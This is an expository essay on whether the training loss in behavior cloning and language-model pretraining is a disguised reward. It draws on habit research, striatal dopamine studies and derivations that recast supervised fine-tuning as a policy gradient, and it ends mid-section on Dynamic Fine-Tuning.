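# Whether the training loss in imitation and next-token learning is a hidden reward

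## The objection that a loss is a reward under another name

Behavior cloning and next-token prediction both train a neural network on records of what people or other agents have done. In behavior cloning, the records are demonstrations, such as a human driver's steering, and the network learns to reproduce the demonstrator's action in each situation. In next-token prediction, the records are text, and the network learns to give high probability to each next token, which is a word or part of a word. Large language models begin with this kind of training, called pretraining.

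Writers often describe imitation and next-token learning as value-free because the network learns to copy what somebody did or wrote, without any information about how well things turned out. Critics answer that training lowers a number, the training loss, and that a loss is a reward with the sign reversed. Who is right depends on what "reward" and "value" mean, and on which facts about a network writers mean to deny when they call it "value-free".

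Take a driver whose car carries a camera. In one frame the road bends left, and the driver steers left. Engineers store the frame together with the action "left". Given the frame, the network produces a raw score, or logit, for each available action: say 2 for left, 1 for straight on and 0 for right. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, which here gives about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. This mapping from a situation to probabilities over actions is the network's policy. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the recorded action:

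loss = −log π(recorded action | situation)

For the frame above, the loss is 0.41. With the same policy, the loss would have been 1.41 if the driver had gone straight and 2.41 if the driver had turned right. A training step computes how the loss changes with each of the network's weights and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

A language model's policy maps the text so far to probabilities over next tokens, and the loss is calculated from the probability given to the token that actually comes next. Suppose a children's book contains the sentence "The moon is made of cheese", and after "The moon is made of" the network gives "rock" a probability of 0.6 and "cheese" 0.2. The loss on "cheese" is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, and training on this sentence raises the probability of "cheese". The calculation doesn't depend on whether the sentence is true or on what a reader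 might do after reading it.

A reward is a number that scores what the learner itself did or brought about, and that training uses to change the policy. Barto and Dietterich (2004), in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, give the example of a mobile phone user who walks around an area with poor coverage, watching the signal strength. Each reading scores the spot where the user is standing but doesn't show where reception is better, so the user has to explore. In a supervised version, someone tells the user where reception is best in a set of example places. This advice is *instructive* feedback, which names the correct action whatever the learner did. The signal readings are *evaluative* feedback, which depends entirely on the action taken. The lecture slides *Evaluative Feedback Week #2* describe instructive feedback as the basis of supervised learning.

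A value estimate is a forecast of reward, and the reward itself arrives only after the act. A phone user who expects four bars of signal by the window and one in the stairwell holds two value estimates, and going to the window because its estimate is higher is a value-based choice. When the estimate is for an action, researchers call it a Q-value.

### Value-free habits

"Value-free" has its most exact meaning in the study of habit, where *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* (Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood, 2021) compares two competing accounts. In the reinforcement learning account, a habit depends on a stored value. For each action in each situation, the animal keeps a number that summarizes how much reward the action has brought, and it favors the action with the highest number. After every outcome, the number moves a fraction of the way towards the reward received, as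 *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* explains. If an action with a stored value of 0.5 brings a reward of 1, its value might rise to 0.55. Researchers call this kind of learning model-free because the animal needs no model of how the action leads to the outcome.

On the older account, the situation triggers the action directly. Someone locks the door when leaving the house because they have so often locked it when leaving before, without using any estimate, new or stored, of what locking is worth. *Habits without values* (Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, 2019) presents a computational model of this account, in which taking an action strengthens it, whatever the outcome.

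Many researchers had matched habits with model-free learning and deliberate, goal-directed action with model-based learning, which plans with a model of consequences. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues class both kinds of learning as value-based, since both represent expected reward. They treat habits as the product of a value-free system, which repeats the actions most often taken in a situation, regardless of outcome. They simulated an agent with both a value-based part and a habit part. For 1,000 trials, action A is rewarded half the time and action B never, and then the odds swap. The value-based part soon comes to favor B, but the habit part keeps favoring A until the agent has been choosing B fairly consistently.

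A value-free system can behave sensibly because it repeats actions chosen by a system that does estimate values. A cloned driver copies a human driver in much the same way. The habit system in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* is fairly similar, since it is a network that learns to predict what the agent's own controlling policy will do.

There is some evidence that people have habits of this kind. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, trained participants over several days on a task that varied how often they chose an option separately from how much reward it gave. Frequent choice in training led to stronger habits at test, and a task with no external reward gave similar evidence. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalyzed seven datasets with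 594 participants and found that fast working memory plus a slow, habit-like association explained their learning better than standard reinforcement learning did. The question is still open. Nebe and colleagues also found that different laboratory measures of habit did not overlap, and Melnikoff and colleagues expect that more than one mechanism is involved. The dispute about neural networks doesn't depend on the answer, because it uses only the distinction between acting on a stored value and acting on no value at all.

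### The devaluation test

Psychologists usually test for habit by outcome devaluation. They make an outcome worthless to the animal and then check, without further training, whether the animal performs the action that used to produce it less often. *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment by Adams in which animals learned a simple task, such as pressing a lever, for a reward. The animals then received the reward paired with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. When they returned to the task, now without rewards, those that had trained only moderately performed the action less.

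Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, used a gentler method. They trained 27 mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. In the last phase of training, a press earned the drink only after an unpredictable wait averaging thirty seconds. Some mice had two days of this phase and others had seven. Each mouse then had 45 minutes of unlimited access to the flavor it had worked for, which took away its appetite for that flavor, followed by a ten-minute test in which pressing the lever produced no drink. On a separate day, each mouse took the test after filling up on the other flavor, so fullness alone could not explain a difference. Mice with two days in the last phase pressed significantly less after filling up on the flavor they had worked for, while mice with seven days pressed about as much on either test day.

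The lever delivers no drink during the test because a mouse that pressed it and got a drink it no longer wanted could learn from that immediately, and the experimenter would then be measuring new learning.

A mouse that keeps pressing the lever is evidently not using a fresh forecast of what the press will bring, but it may still be using a stored value. It learned that value when it wanted the drink, and 45 minutes of drinking away from the lever do not change it. The stored-value and value-free accounts of habit therefore both predict that a well-trained animal will keep pressing, so showing that a habit is strictly value-free requires other evidence.

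### The objection at full strength

A network starts with random weights and no useful policy, and it gains its abilities through weight changes that lower the loss. A lower loss is better by definition, so training applies a standard of better and worse to the network's output on every example. Reinforcement learning also adjusts weights to improve a number, but it raises the number instead of lowering it. Multiplying the loss by minus one seems to remove this difference. The network is then rewarded for matching its data, so nothing trained this way is value-free, and people who say otherwise have overlooked a reward because it is called a loss.

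Barto and Dietterich support the algebraic step in this objection. They write that any supervised task can be converted into a reinforcement learning task by treating smaller losses as larger rewards, but that it is unclear why anyone would want to, since the result is a harder problem. In Arbital's *Reinforcement learning and linguistic convention*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano cites Barto's remark and chooses to use "reinforcement learning" for nearly all learning from numerical feedback, including supervised learning. He acknowledges that this is much broader than the usual meaning.

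The LessWrong forum thread *Does a LLM have a utility function?* contains a blunter version of the objection. (A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes according to how much an agent prefers them.) One commenter answers yes, saying that the model wants to find the best token, meaning the most likely one, and that its utility function is "a line of code necessary for training". Another comment describes GPT as a hill-climbing algorithm, which must have a utility function to judge whether a choice is an improvement. Someone replies that this is the training signal, which is different from a utility function. The replier credits the idea to "Reward is not the optimization target", but admits to never having read it. In that piece, the researcher Alex Turner argues that reward shapes an agent without necessarily becoming the agent's goal.

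The training procedure does the hill-climbing, by computing the slope of the loss and adjusting the weights, and the comment wrongly attributes this to the network. The trained network takes in text and outputs probabilities, and it does not need the loss to do this. When it writes something new, there is no loss to compute anyway, because there is no recorded next token to compare with.

In September 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put a more careful version of this objection to Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. In the interview, *Richard Sutton*, Patel argued that a language model does have a goal, next-token prediction, and that its early training resembles reinforcement learning over a very short horizon, because the model guesses a token, the text contains a different one, and the model adjusts. Sutton would not call this a goal, because predicting tokens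 does not influence which tokens come. Patel agreed that it was not a goal about the external world but kept the comparison. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* the following month, Patel (2025) said that "imitation learning is just short horizon RL" and that "the episode is a token long," where an episode is one complete run of the task.

Sutton's point was about consequences, and the forum reply distinguished training a system from how the system itself chooses. Both points can hold even if a number shaped the network, but the critics tend to argue as if that were the only thing in dispute.

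### Three questions

The word "reward" bundles together claims that can be true or false separately:

- Does a number shape the learning?
- Does that number score the consequences of the learner's own actions?
- Does the trained network consult a value estimate when it acts?

A number does shape the learning in behavior cloning and next-token prediction, and anyone who calls that learning "value-free" should concede this. The concession does little to weaken the term, because the same seems to be true of the best biological candidate for a value-free system. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, had mice listen to a burst of mostly low or mostly high tones and then go to a port on the left or the right for a reward. In the tail of the striatum, a part of the brain, they recorded a dopamine signal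 that followed the mouse's movements. The signal was large when the sound did not yet predict the movement, shrank as the mice learned the task, and grew again when an unfamiliar noise replaced the usual sound. It did not change significantly when the reward was larger or smaller than expected. When the experimenters triggered dopamine release in the same area, the mice became more likely to repeat the action paired with the sound.

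This error drives learning and shrinks as learning proceeds, as a loss does, and it carries no information about how good anything was. In the researchers' models, the error alone could not teach an animal which port gives a reward, a limit that matters for cloning too. A second dopamine signal, which does track reward, had to get the right action chosen before repetition could make it a habit. If being shaped by an error were enough to make a system value-based, the habit system in these mice would also count as value-based, and the term "value-free" would apply to almost nothing.

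The driver in the example turned left before training began, so the network's predictions can't affect the drive. If the network puts 0.9 on turning right, no car leaves the road, the label is still "left", and the frame can be used for training again. Although Christiano uses terminology broadly, he says the most important simplification in supervised learning is that the information the algorithm receives does not depend on its behavior, so it doesn't need to explore and can reuse its data. Barto and Dietterich make nearly the same distinction. Supervised examples come from a fixed distribution, whereas a reinforcement learner chooses which points to try.

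A critic can answer that outputting a probability is itself an act, and that the loss scores it. The loss does depend on the network's output, but it measures agreement with the record. If the driver had misjudged the bend and steered left into a ditch, the policy that gave "left" a probability of 0.67 would still have a loss of 0.41. Engineers who discard the drives that ended in ditches do let consequences into the data, but these are consequences of the driver's actions, not the network's. Whether the loss can still be written as a reward depends on what one counts as the action.

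The training signal does not determine how the finished network chooses its actions. Policy gradient methods, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms, raise the probability of sampled actions in proportion to the reward that followed. The reward scores the learner's own actions, yet the trained network can be just a mapping from situations to action probabilities, with no component for estimating value. Conversely, engineers could use supervised learning to train a network on chess positions labeled with a strong program's estimate of the chance of winning, then have it play by picking the move that leads to the position it rates highest. This network would choose every move by estimated value, even though it had never received a reward for a move of its own.

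The chess network compares values at every move, even when its weights are frozen. One answer in the forum thread correctly observes that a deployed language model has frozen weights, so its score on the training objective can no longer affect what it does. But frozen weights alone don't rule out a network comparing values when it acts.

The loss therefore doesn't settle whether a cloned driver or a pretrained language model estimates value. Nobody built a value estimator into either, and cross-entropy does not require one. But people who drive, or who write about chess games, often act on forecasts of how things will go, and a network might learn to compute something like those forecasts if that helps it predict what people do next. Finding out whether it does requires examining the network or testing its behavior.

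## How a supervised update changes a policy

A network learns from a recorded action by moving its logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities. A little calculus gives the size and direction of the move. Write z for the logits and suppose the recorded action is number k. Its probability π_k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all the actions, so the cross-entropy loss is

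loss = −log π_k = −z_k + log Σ exp(z_j)

The term −z_k falls by one for every unit added to the recorded action's logit and does not depend on the other logits. The term log Σ exp(z_j) rises with every logit, and its slope with respect to z_i is exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j), which is just π_i. The slope of the loss is therefore π_k − 1 for the recorded action and π_i for each of the others. To put this in one line, let y be the *one-hot vector* of the recorded action, a list with 1 in that action's place and 0 everywhere else. Training goes down the slope, so the logits change by

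change in logits = η (y − π)

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

In the frame where the road bends left, the policy assigned probabilities of 0.67 to left, 0.24 to straight on and 0.09 to right. The driver steered left, so y − π is (0.33, −0.24, −0.09). These entries add up to zero, so the logit for left rises by as much as the other two fall combined. The logit for straight on falls further than the logit for right because the policy gave straight on a higher probability.

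Suppose an untrained policy has all three logits at 0, so each action has a probability of 1/3. If the recorded action is left and the learning rate is 1, one update changes the logits by (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), and softmax then gives probabilities of about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. Training on the same frame again raises the probability of left to 0.72, and a third update raises it to 0.80. The updates shrink because the change to left's logit is 1 minus left's current probability, which falls from 0.67 to 0.42 to 0.28.

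Training a real network adjusts its weights, which changes the logits. The backpropagation algorithm multiplies y − π by the sensitivity of each logit to each weight. The network uses the same weights in every situation, so a step on one frame also changes the policy in similar frames. The step uses only the situation and y from the record, not how the drive ended.

Demonstrators often disagree. If seven drivers in ten turn left at a junction and three go straight on, the average of y is (0.7, 0.3, 0), and the average step is zero once the policy gives the same probabilities. Cross-entropy training therefore pushes a policy towards choosing each action as often as the demonstrators do, including common mistakes.

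### The same vector, multiplied by a reward

REINFORCE is one of the simplest policy gradient methods. The learner samples an action from its own policy, carries it out and receives a reward R. The logits then change by

change in logits = η R (e − π)

where e is the one-hot vector of the action that the learner sampled. This is the supervised step with a reward in front of it and with the learner's own action in place of the recorded one.

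The formula comes from the gradient of the average reward, Σ π_a R_a, with respect to the logits. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and the gradient of log π_a is e_a − π, as above, where e_a is the one-hot vector for action a. The gradient of the average reward is therefore the average of R_a (e_a − π) over actions sampled from the learner's own policy. REINFORCE estimates that average from one sample at a time.

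Two cases again start from probabilities of 1/3 and a learning rate of 1. In the first, the driver steered left and the network trains on the record. In the second, the network is driving and samples left itself. The table gives the probability of left after one step.

| What followed the left turn | Reward | After a supervised step | After a REINFORCE step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car stayed on the road | 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
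| Nothing worth scoring | 0 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| The car went into a ditch | −1 | 0.58 | 0.16 |

A reward of 0 does not change the policy. A reward of −1 reverses the vector, so straight on and right rise to 0.42 each. The supervised step is the same in all three rows.

A supervised step looks like a REINFORCE step whose reward is always 1. The two steps agree exactly in the top row, and critics who call the loss a reward can cite this match. But the learner didn't choose the recorded action, and the two updates match on average over the learner's own samples only if the reward includes an importance weight, which corrects for the difference between the demonstrator's choices and the learner's. A reward that stays at 1 even when the car leaves the road also doesn't distinguish good driving from bad.

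The difference between supervised training and REINFORCE is clearer in their average steps than in single steps. If demonstrators take action i with frequency p_i, supervised training moves its logit by η (p_i − π_i) on average. REINFORCE moves it by η π_i (R_i − R̄), where R_i is the reward for that action and R̄ is the average reward under the current policy. Suppose that at the junction, turning left earns 1 and going straight on earns 0.9, and that the policy already matches the drivers at 0.7 and 0.3. The average supervised step is then zero. The average reward is 0.97, so with a learning rate of 1, REINFORCE raises the logit for left by 0.7 × 0.03, or 0.021, and lowers the logit for straight on by the same amount. Further updates keep favoring left until the policy almost never goes straight. The cloned policy would still go straight 30% of the time even if doing so earned a large negative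 reward, as long as the recorded drivers had gone straight that often.

### Where the feedback comes from

The two formulas show the difference between instructive and evaluative feedback. In the supervised step, the record supplies y, which identifies an action and doesn't depend on the policy. The policy affects the step only through π, which determines how far its probabilities still have to move toward y. In REINFORCE, e comes from the action the learner itself chose, and the environment supplies only the reward R.

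With evaluative feedback, a single step can reinforce a mediocre action. Suppose the reward is 0.5 for going left, 1 for going straight and 0 for going right. If the learner samples left from the untrained policy, REINFORCE raises the probability of left from 0.33 to 0.45, although going straight would have earned twice the reward. Over many samples the error corrects itself, provided the learner also tries going straight, because the expected step is zero for left, whose reward equals the average, and positive for straight.

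Language-model training normally uses *teacher forcing*. At every position, the model receives the text's own earlier tokens as input, whatever it predicted for them, so a mistake at one position can't affect the input at the next. In the children's book example, the model gave "rock" a probability of 0.6, but the next prediction still starts from "The moon is made of cheese". Because the whole text is available in advance, the computer can calculate the losses for all positions at once.

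A driving network trained by imitation learns the same way, since each recorded frame results from the human's steering. When the network drives, its own steering determines the next frame. Similarly, when a language model generates text, its own tokens become its input.

Describing pretraining as reinforcement learning with one-token episodes overlooks the fact that pretraining involves no sampling. In an ordinary one-step reinforcement learning problem, the learner samples an action and finds out how well that action did. The pretraining update instead uses the model's full list of probabilities and a label that existed before the model ran.

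### The habit rule

The model of habit by Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig uses almost the same subtraction. Collingwood (2025), in *A Computational Model of Habits in the Brain*, writes it in two lines:

error = a − H

new H = H + α × error

Here H is the strength of the habit of taking a given action in a given situation, a is 1 if the animal just took that action and 0 if it took another, and α is a learning rate. If three actions each start with a strength of 1/3 and α is 0.1, one left turn raises the strength for turning left to 0.4 and lowers the other two to 0.3.

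The habit rule does not contain a reward. The update for a stored value Q has the same form, but uses the reward R in place of the action: new Q = Q + α (R − Q).

Later studies of human choice use the same form. In *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior*, habit strengths start at 0.5. Each choice moves the chosen option's strength towards 1 and the other's towards 0, and the learning rate determines how much earlier choices count. *Signatures of Perseveration and Heuristic-Based Directed Exploration* uses a close variant. A learning rate of 1 leaves only a tendency to repeat the last choice, while a rate near 0 gives earlier choices a lasting influence.

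The habit rule changes the strengths themselves, whereas cross-entropy training changes logits, so the two don't produce identical numbers, but they have a common source. Collingwood describes a related model by the neuroscientist Rafal Bogacz, in which the habit system uses a bell curve centered on the habit strength to represent how vigorously the animal is likely to act. Raising the log probability of the action the animal took yields the same error as in the habit rule, action minus habit strength, multiplied by the intensity of the stimulus. The negative of that log probability is the cross-entropy loss for a continuous action. A habit can therefore be value-free in the psychologists' sense and still result from lowering a loss.

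A habit differs from a cloned policy mainly in whose actions it copies. A behavior-cloning network copies a demonstrator, and a language model copies the writers of its training text, while a habit copies the animal's own past actions. The animal experienced the results of those actions, although the rule that forms the habit doesn't use the results.

In the full model, as Collingwood describes it, the animal's drive towards an action is a weighted sum of the action's habit strength and its estimated value, and softmax turns the drives into choice probabilities. The habit's share grows when one habit strength stands out from the rest, and shrinks when the estimated values of the actions differ widely. The update rule doesn't distinguish between actions that habit selected and those that the value-based system selected. Miller and colleagues describe behavior as "passed on" from one system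 to the other in this way.

### A policy that copies itself

Without another source of actions, copying has nothing to teach. Suppose a policy generates its own training data, and the network trains on every sample, good or bad. It samples action a with probability π_a, and the supervised step is then the one-hot vector of a minus π. Averaging over the samples gives

Σ π_a (e_a − π) = π − π = 0

The probability-weighted average of the one-hot vectors is the policy. At the bend, where the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the network samples left 67% of the time, and the logit for left then rises by 0.33. The other 33% of the time, that logit falls by 0.67, so its average change is zero.

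The same result follows from the average supervised step, p − π, when the demonstrator and the learner are the same policy. It also follows from REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for every action, because no action then earns more than the average. In the top row of the table, the update raised the probability of left to 0.58, but the learner could also have sampled straight on or right and raised that instead.

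The identity holds only on average. Individual updates are not zero, so a policy that trains on a small number of its own samples will wander, sometimes a long way. But the logits do not move in any particular direction on average, so the wandering does not tend to improve the driving.

The samples also have to be unfiltered. If engineers discard the drives that ended in a ditch and train on the rest, each step is a REINFORCE step with a reward of 1 for a drive they kept and 0 for one they discarded. Suppose only left keeps the car on the road. The average step, counting discarded samples as zero, is then one third of (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), so the probability of left rises. The loss function is unchanged, but the engineers have chosen the data by judging how each drive turned out.

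The identity also fails if the policy samples differently. If a network always outputs its most probable action and then trains on that output, the action becomes even more probable. The training strengthens an existing preference without adding information about whether that preference is good.

Habits can amplify themselves in the same way, depending on how habit strengths turn into choices. Take two actions with strengths of 0.6 and 0.4. If the model applies softmax directly to these numbers, the animal picks the stronger habit about 55% of the time. That is below its strength of 0.6, so the strengths drift back towards equality. If the model first multiplies the strengths by 5, the animal picks the stronger habit about 73% of the time, and that habit grows. A habit system on its own could therefore settle into a routine, but which routine would depend on chance early choices.

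In simulations by Greenstreet and colleagues, a mouse with only the value-free system could not learn the tone task and kept choosing each side about half the time. A mouse with only a value-based system learned it, and one with both systems learned it fastest. The two successful versions improved at the same rate at first, because early learning depended entirely on reward. The value-free system started to help once the simulated mouse was choosing fairly consistently and so had choices worth repeating.

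### Action prediction errors in dopamine

The same 2025 *Nature* study provides the most direct evidence that brains contain a teaching signal of this kind. Researchers call the difference between the action taken and the action predicted an *action prediction error*. For an action the animal takes, the error is 1 minus the action's strength, so it should shrink with practice, much as the entry for left shrank from 0.67 to 0.42 to 0.28. The dopamine signal in the tail of the striatum shrank this way as real mice learned the tone task.

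The researchers first showed that learning depends on this area. They destroyed the tail of the striatum in 11 mice, which then learned more slowly than 10 control mice and reached a lower peak. Removing only the dopamine neurons that project there also impaired learning but did not slow the mice's movements between the ports. A drug that blocks NMDA receptors, which many synapses need to change, impaired learning when the researchers infused it during training but did not impair mice that already knew the task.

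Greenstreet and colleagues removed the part of the signal they could predict from the mice's speed and turning angle, and the rest still declined over training. They checked this because trained mice move differently from beginners, so the decline might have reflected movement. The signal was also smaller on average when a mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard the same sound. This comparison and the test in which an unfamiliar noise enlarged the signal each used six mice.

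To test whether the dopamine signal drives learning, the researchers used light to trigger dopamine release on one side of the brain as a mouse heard a sound that called for a turn to the opposite side. Each session began with 150 trials without light. Over the rest of the session, the mice became more likely to choose the side opposite the stimulation. The light did not bias choices on the trials when it was on, which suggests that it strengthened an association rather than directly pushing the mouse to one side. Releasing dopamine later, when the mouse reached a port and found out whether it had earned water, produced no bias. Natural variation in the signal was consistent with this. After a larger response, a mouse was more likely to repeat its choice, and its next path was more like the last one.

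Two further experiments tested whether this error acts as a reward. When mice could choose freely between ports, they favored a port paired with dopamine release in the ventral striatum, where dopamine follows reward, but not one paired with release in the tail of the striatum. Mice also neither sought out nor avoided a place where they received stimulation in the tail. They showed no sign of wanting the signal, even though it could change what they did on hearing a sound.

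The simulations predicted that the tail of the striatum would begin to matter only after a mouse had started to choose well. Greenstreet and colleagues tested this by switching off neurons there at different stages of training. This had no significant effect on choices early on, but its effects grew consistently once the mice were getting more than about 65% of trials right. In expert mice, silencing the tail impaired performance, while silencing the dorsomedial striatum, a region that researchers link to goal-directed action, did not. We would expect this order if the habit system copies choices that another system has already learned to make.

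In The Transmitter's *Some dopamine neurons signal default behaviors to reinforce habits*, Bogacz, whose model had predicted such a signal, said that the study supports the model's key predictions. Nathaniel Daw, a neuroscientist at Princeton University, told the magazine that an important test was missing. When a monkey expects juice and none comes, its reward-related dopamine activity dips. If the new signal is a prediction error about actions, it should dip when an animal withholds the action predicted for that situation. The dip for a withheld action corresponds to the negative entries in the vector y − π, which belong to actions that the policy gave some probability but that the record does not contain.

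Marcus Stephenson-Jones, who co-led the study, replied that holding back a movement often involves tensing muscles, which might produce a positive error. Greenstreet and colleagues never observed dips at the time of an action, and their model of the signal sets negative errors to zero. They write that this leaves the algorithm's general properties unchanged. On its own, however, a rule without negative errors never weakens an old association, so after a mouse switches sides, the old habit stays as strong as it was. If the old habit is already near its maximum of 1, the new one can do little more than match it. So far, the evidence supports a signal that strengthens the action taken, but it is not yet known whether a similar signal weakens the alternatives.

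Collingwood reanalyzed the recordings from six of the mice and concluded that action prediction errors describe them better than reward prediction errors do. The simulated reward signals peaked too late, because the reward arrives after the movement. Bogacz supervised the thesis, so the reanalysis is not independent. A model with no learning, whose signal simply follows the mouse's speed, also roughly matched the timing of the peaks and their decline. The shrinking signal is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears, and the case depends more on the unfamiliar noise and the stimulation experiments.

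Dopamine in the tail of the striatum has at least one other role. Other laboratories found that it responds to threats such as a puff of air or a loud sound, and proposed that it represents errors in predicting threat. Greenstreet and colleagues saw threat responses in the same region of the same mice. They suggest that separate groups of dopamine neurons may be responsible for the two roles, but future work would have to confirm this.

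Value-free errors may extend beyond actions. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine in two other parts of the striatum while rats learned which neutral cues go together, before any reward was involved. Dopamine release followed errors in predicting the neutral cues and, once rewards were introduced, errors in predicting reward. Learning which neutral cue comes next resembles next-token prediction more closely than habit does, because the prediction target does not come from the rat's own actions. But the same regions responded to both kinds of error, so their signal was not value-free throughout, unlike the signal in the tail of the striatum.

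## Rewriting the supervised loss as a reward

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the cross-entropy training of a pretrained language model on chosen example answers, such as worked solutions to math problems. The claim that a loss is a reward has its best mathematical support in SFT. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the SFT gradient as a policy gradient with an explicit reward and uses the result to design a different training method. The algebra is correct, and the disagreement is about what it implies.

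### The derivation line by line

Let x be a question and y\* the reference answer, meaning the one in the training data. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model produces the whole answer y. The loss on this example is −log π(y\* | x), and its gradient is

∇ loss = −∇ log π(y\* | x)

The model could also have written many other answers. To bring them in, Wu and colleagues sum over every possible answer and multiply each term by an indicator, 1[y = y\*], which equals 1 for the reference answer and 0 for all the others:

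∇ loss = −Σ 1[y = y\*] ∇ log π(y | x)

Only the reference term survives, so the value is the same as before. The next line multiplies and divides each term by the model's own probability for that answer:

∇ loss = −Σ π(y | x) · (1[y = y\*] / π(y | x)) · ∇ log π(y | x)

A sum weighted by π is an average over answers sampled from the model, which gives

∇ loss = −E [ (1 / π(y | x)) · 1[y = y\*] · ∇ log π(y | x) ], with y sampled from the model

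The policy gradient is the average of R(y) ∇ log π(y | x) over the model's own samples, so the supervised gradient now has the same form. The minus sign is there because training minimizes a loss and maximizes a reward. In the supervised gradient, the reward is 1 for reproducing the reference answer and 0 for anything else, multiplied by an importance weight of 1/π.

The derivation requires only that the model give the reference answer a nonzero probability, which softmax guarantees. In practice, SFT programs compute the first line, which involves no sampling, and nobody runs the procedure in the last line. If the reference answer had a probability of 0.01, following that procedure literally would mean sampling about 99 useless answers for each useful one, then multiplying the useful step by 100.

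### Expected reward as a probability

There is a shorter route to the same result. If a model earns 1 for writing the reference answer and 0 otherwise, its expected reward J is simply the probability that it writes that answer:

J = π(y\* | x)

A policy gradient method maximizes J, while SFT maximizes log J. The gradient of log J is the gradient of J divided by J, so the SFT gradient is the policy gradient divided by π(y\* | x). The table shows the change in the reference answer's logit after one update with a learning rate of 1, treating each possible answer as a single action with one logit.

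| Probability of the reference answer | SFT step | Average policy gradient step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) compares the supervised and reward-based update rules for a simple classifier. If the reference answer gets a reward of 1 and every other answer gets 0, the reward-based update equals the supervised update multiplied by the classifier's probability for the reference answer.

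The ratio 1/π is also the average number of samples a model would need to produce the reference answer, which is 100 when the answer's probability is 0.01 and 2 when it is 0.5. It measures how much the learner gains from being shown the answer instead of having to find it, which is the advantage of instructive over evaluative feedback.

Wu and colleagues treat the weight as a defect because, they argue, the gradient becomes too large and training unstable when the model gives the reference answer a low probability. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that the sampling probability cancels the weight on average, so the gradient on the logits stays bounded. The SFT step in the table can't exceed 1. It looks very large next to the policy gradient step because that step is close to zero when the model rarely succeeds.

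When each question has one reference answer and the model is flexible enough to learn them all, the same policy maximizes both J and log J. The best policies can differ when the data contain different answers to the same question. Suppose a policy gets a reward of 1 for matching what the next recorded driver did at the junction where seven drivers in ten turn left and three go straight on. Always turning left gets an average reward of 0.7, while copying the drivers' frequencies gets 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58. Cross-entropy training leads to the second policy, so it does not maximize even the reward for matching the record.

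### A lower bound on expected reward

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, reach a related result by a different route, building on older work in robotics and policy search. They start with answers from some earlier policy, π_ref, which may be a person or another model, and a reward R that is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The expected reward of the policy in training is

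J = Σ π(y) R(y) = Σ π_ref(y) · (π(y) / π_ref(y)) · R(y)

For any positive number u, u is at least 1 + log u, and the two are equal only when u is 1. Putting the ratio π/π_ref in place of u gives

J ≥ Σ π_ref(y) R(y) log π(y) + constant

The constant depends on π_ref and R but not on the policy being trained. Since R is 0 for failures, the sum includes only successes, and it equals π_ref's success rate times the average log probability of the successful answers. That average is the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed, so lowering the loss on successful answers raises a lower bound on the expected reward.

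The lower bound on expected reward loosens as training moves the policy away from π_ref, as Qin and Springenberg acknowledge. If a question has one correct answer, to which π_ref gives a probability of 0.1 and the trained policy gives a probability of π, the true expected reward is π and the bound is 0.1 × (1 + ln(π/0.1)). Both are 0.1 at the start of training. When π has risen to 0.5, the bound is 0.26, and when π is 0.9, the bound is only 0.32.

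*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) restates the result without the constant. Dropping it doesn't change which policy maximizes the right-hand side, but it makes the inequality trivial. The inequality then holds for every policy, because a log probability is never positive and this expected reward is never negative.

The bound also depends on someone having separated successes from failures. If every recorded answer counts as a success, R is 1 everywhere and J is 1 for every policy. The right-hand side, with its constant, is then 1 minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy is from π_ref. Ordinary behavior cloning, which involves no selection, maximizes this lower bound by making the policy more like its source, but the expected reward stays at 1.

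To tighten the bound, Qin and Springenberg give more weight to examples that have become more likely under the current policy. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on 1,000 curated reasoning traces. It scored 66.7% on the AIME 2024 math competition, against 56.7% with ordinary SFT, a difference of three problems out of 30. On MATH500, a larger set, it scored 94.8%, against 94.4% with ordinary SFT.

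### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

If the weight 1/π causes the problem with SFT, the obvious fix is to multiply by π. Wu and colleagues call this Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT). With a one-line code change, DFT multiplies the usual loss on each token of the reference answer by the probability the model gave that token, treating this multiplier as a constant when taking the gradient. The gradient of log π is ∇π/π, so the multiplier cancels the denominator and leaves ∇π. DFT therefore follows the gradient of each reference token's probability, while SFT follows the gradient of its log probability.

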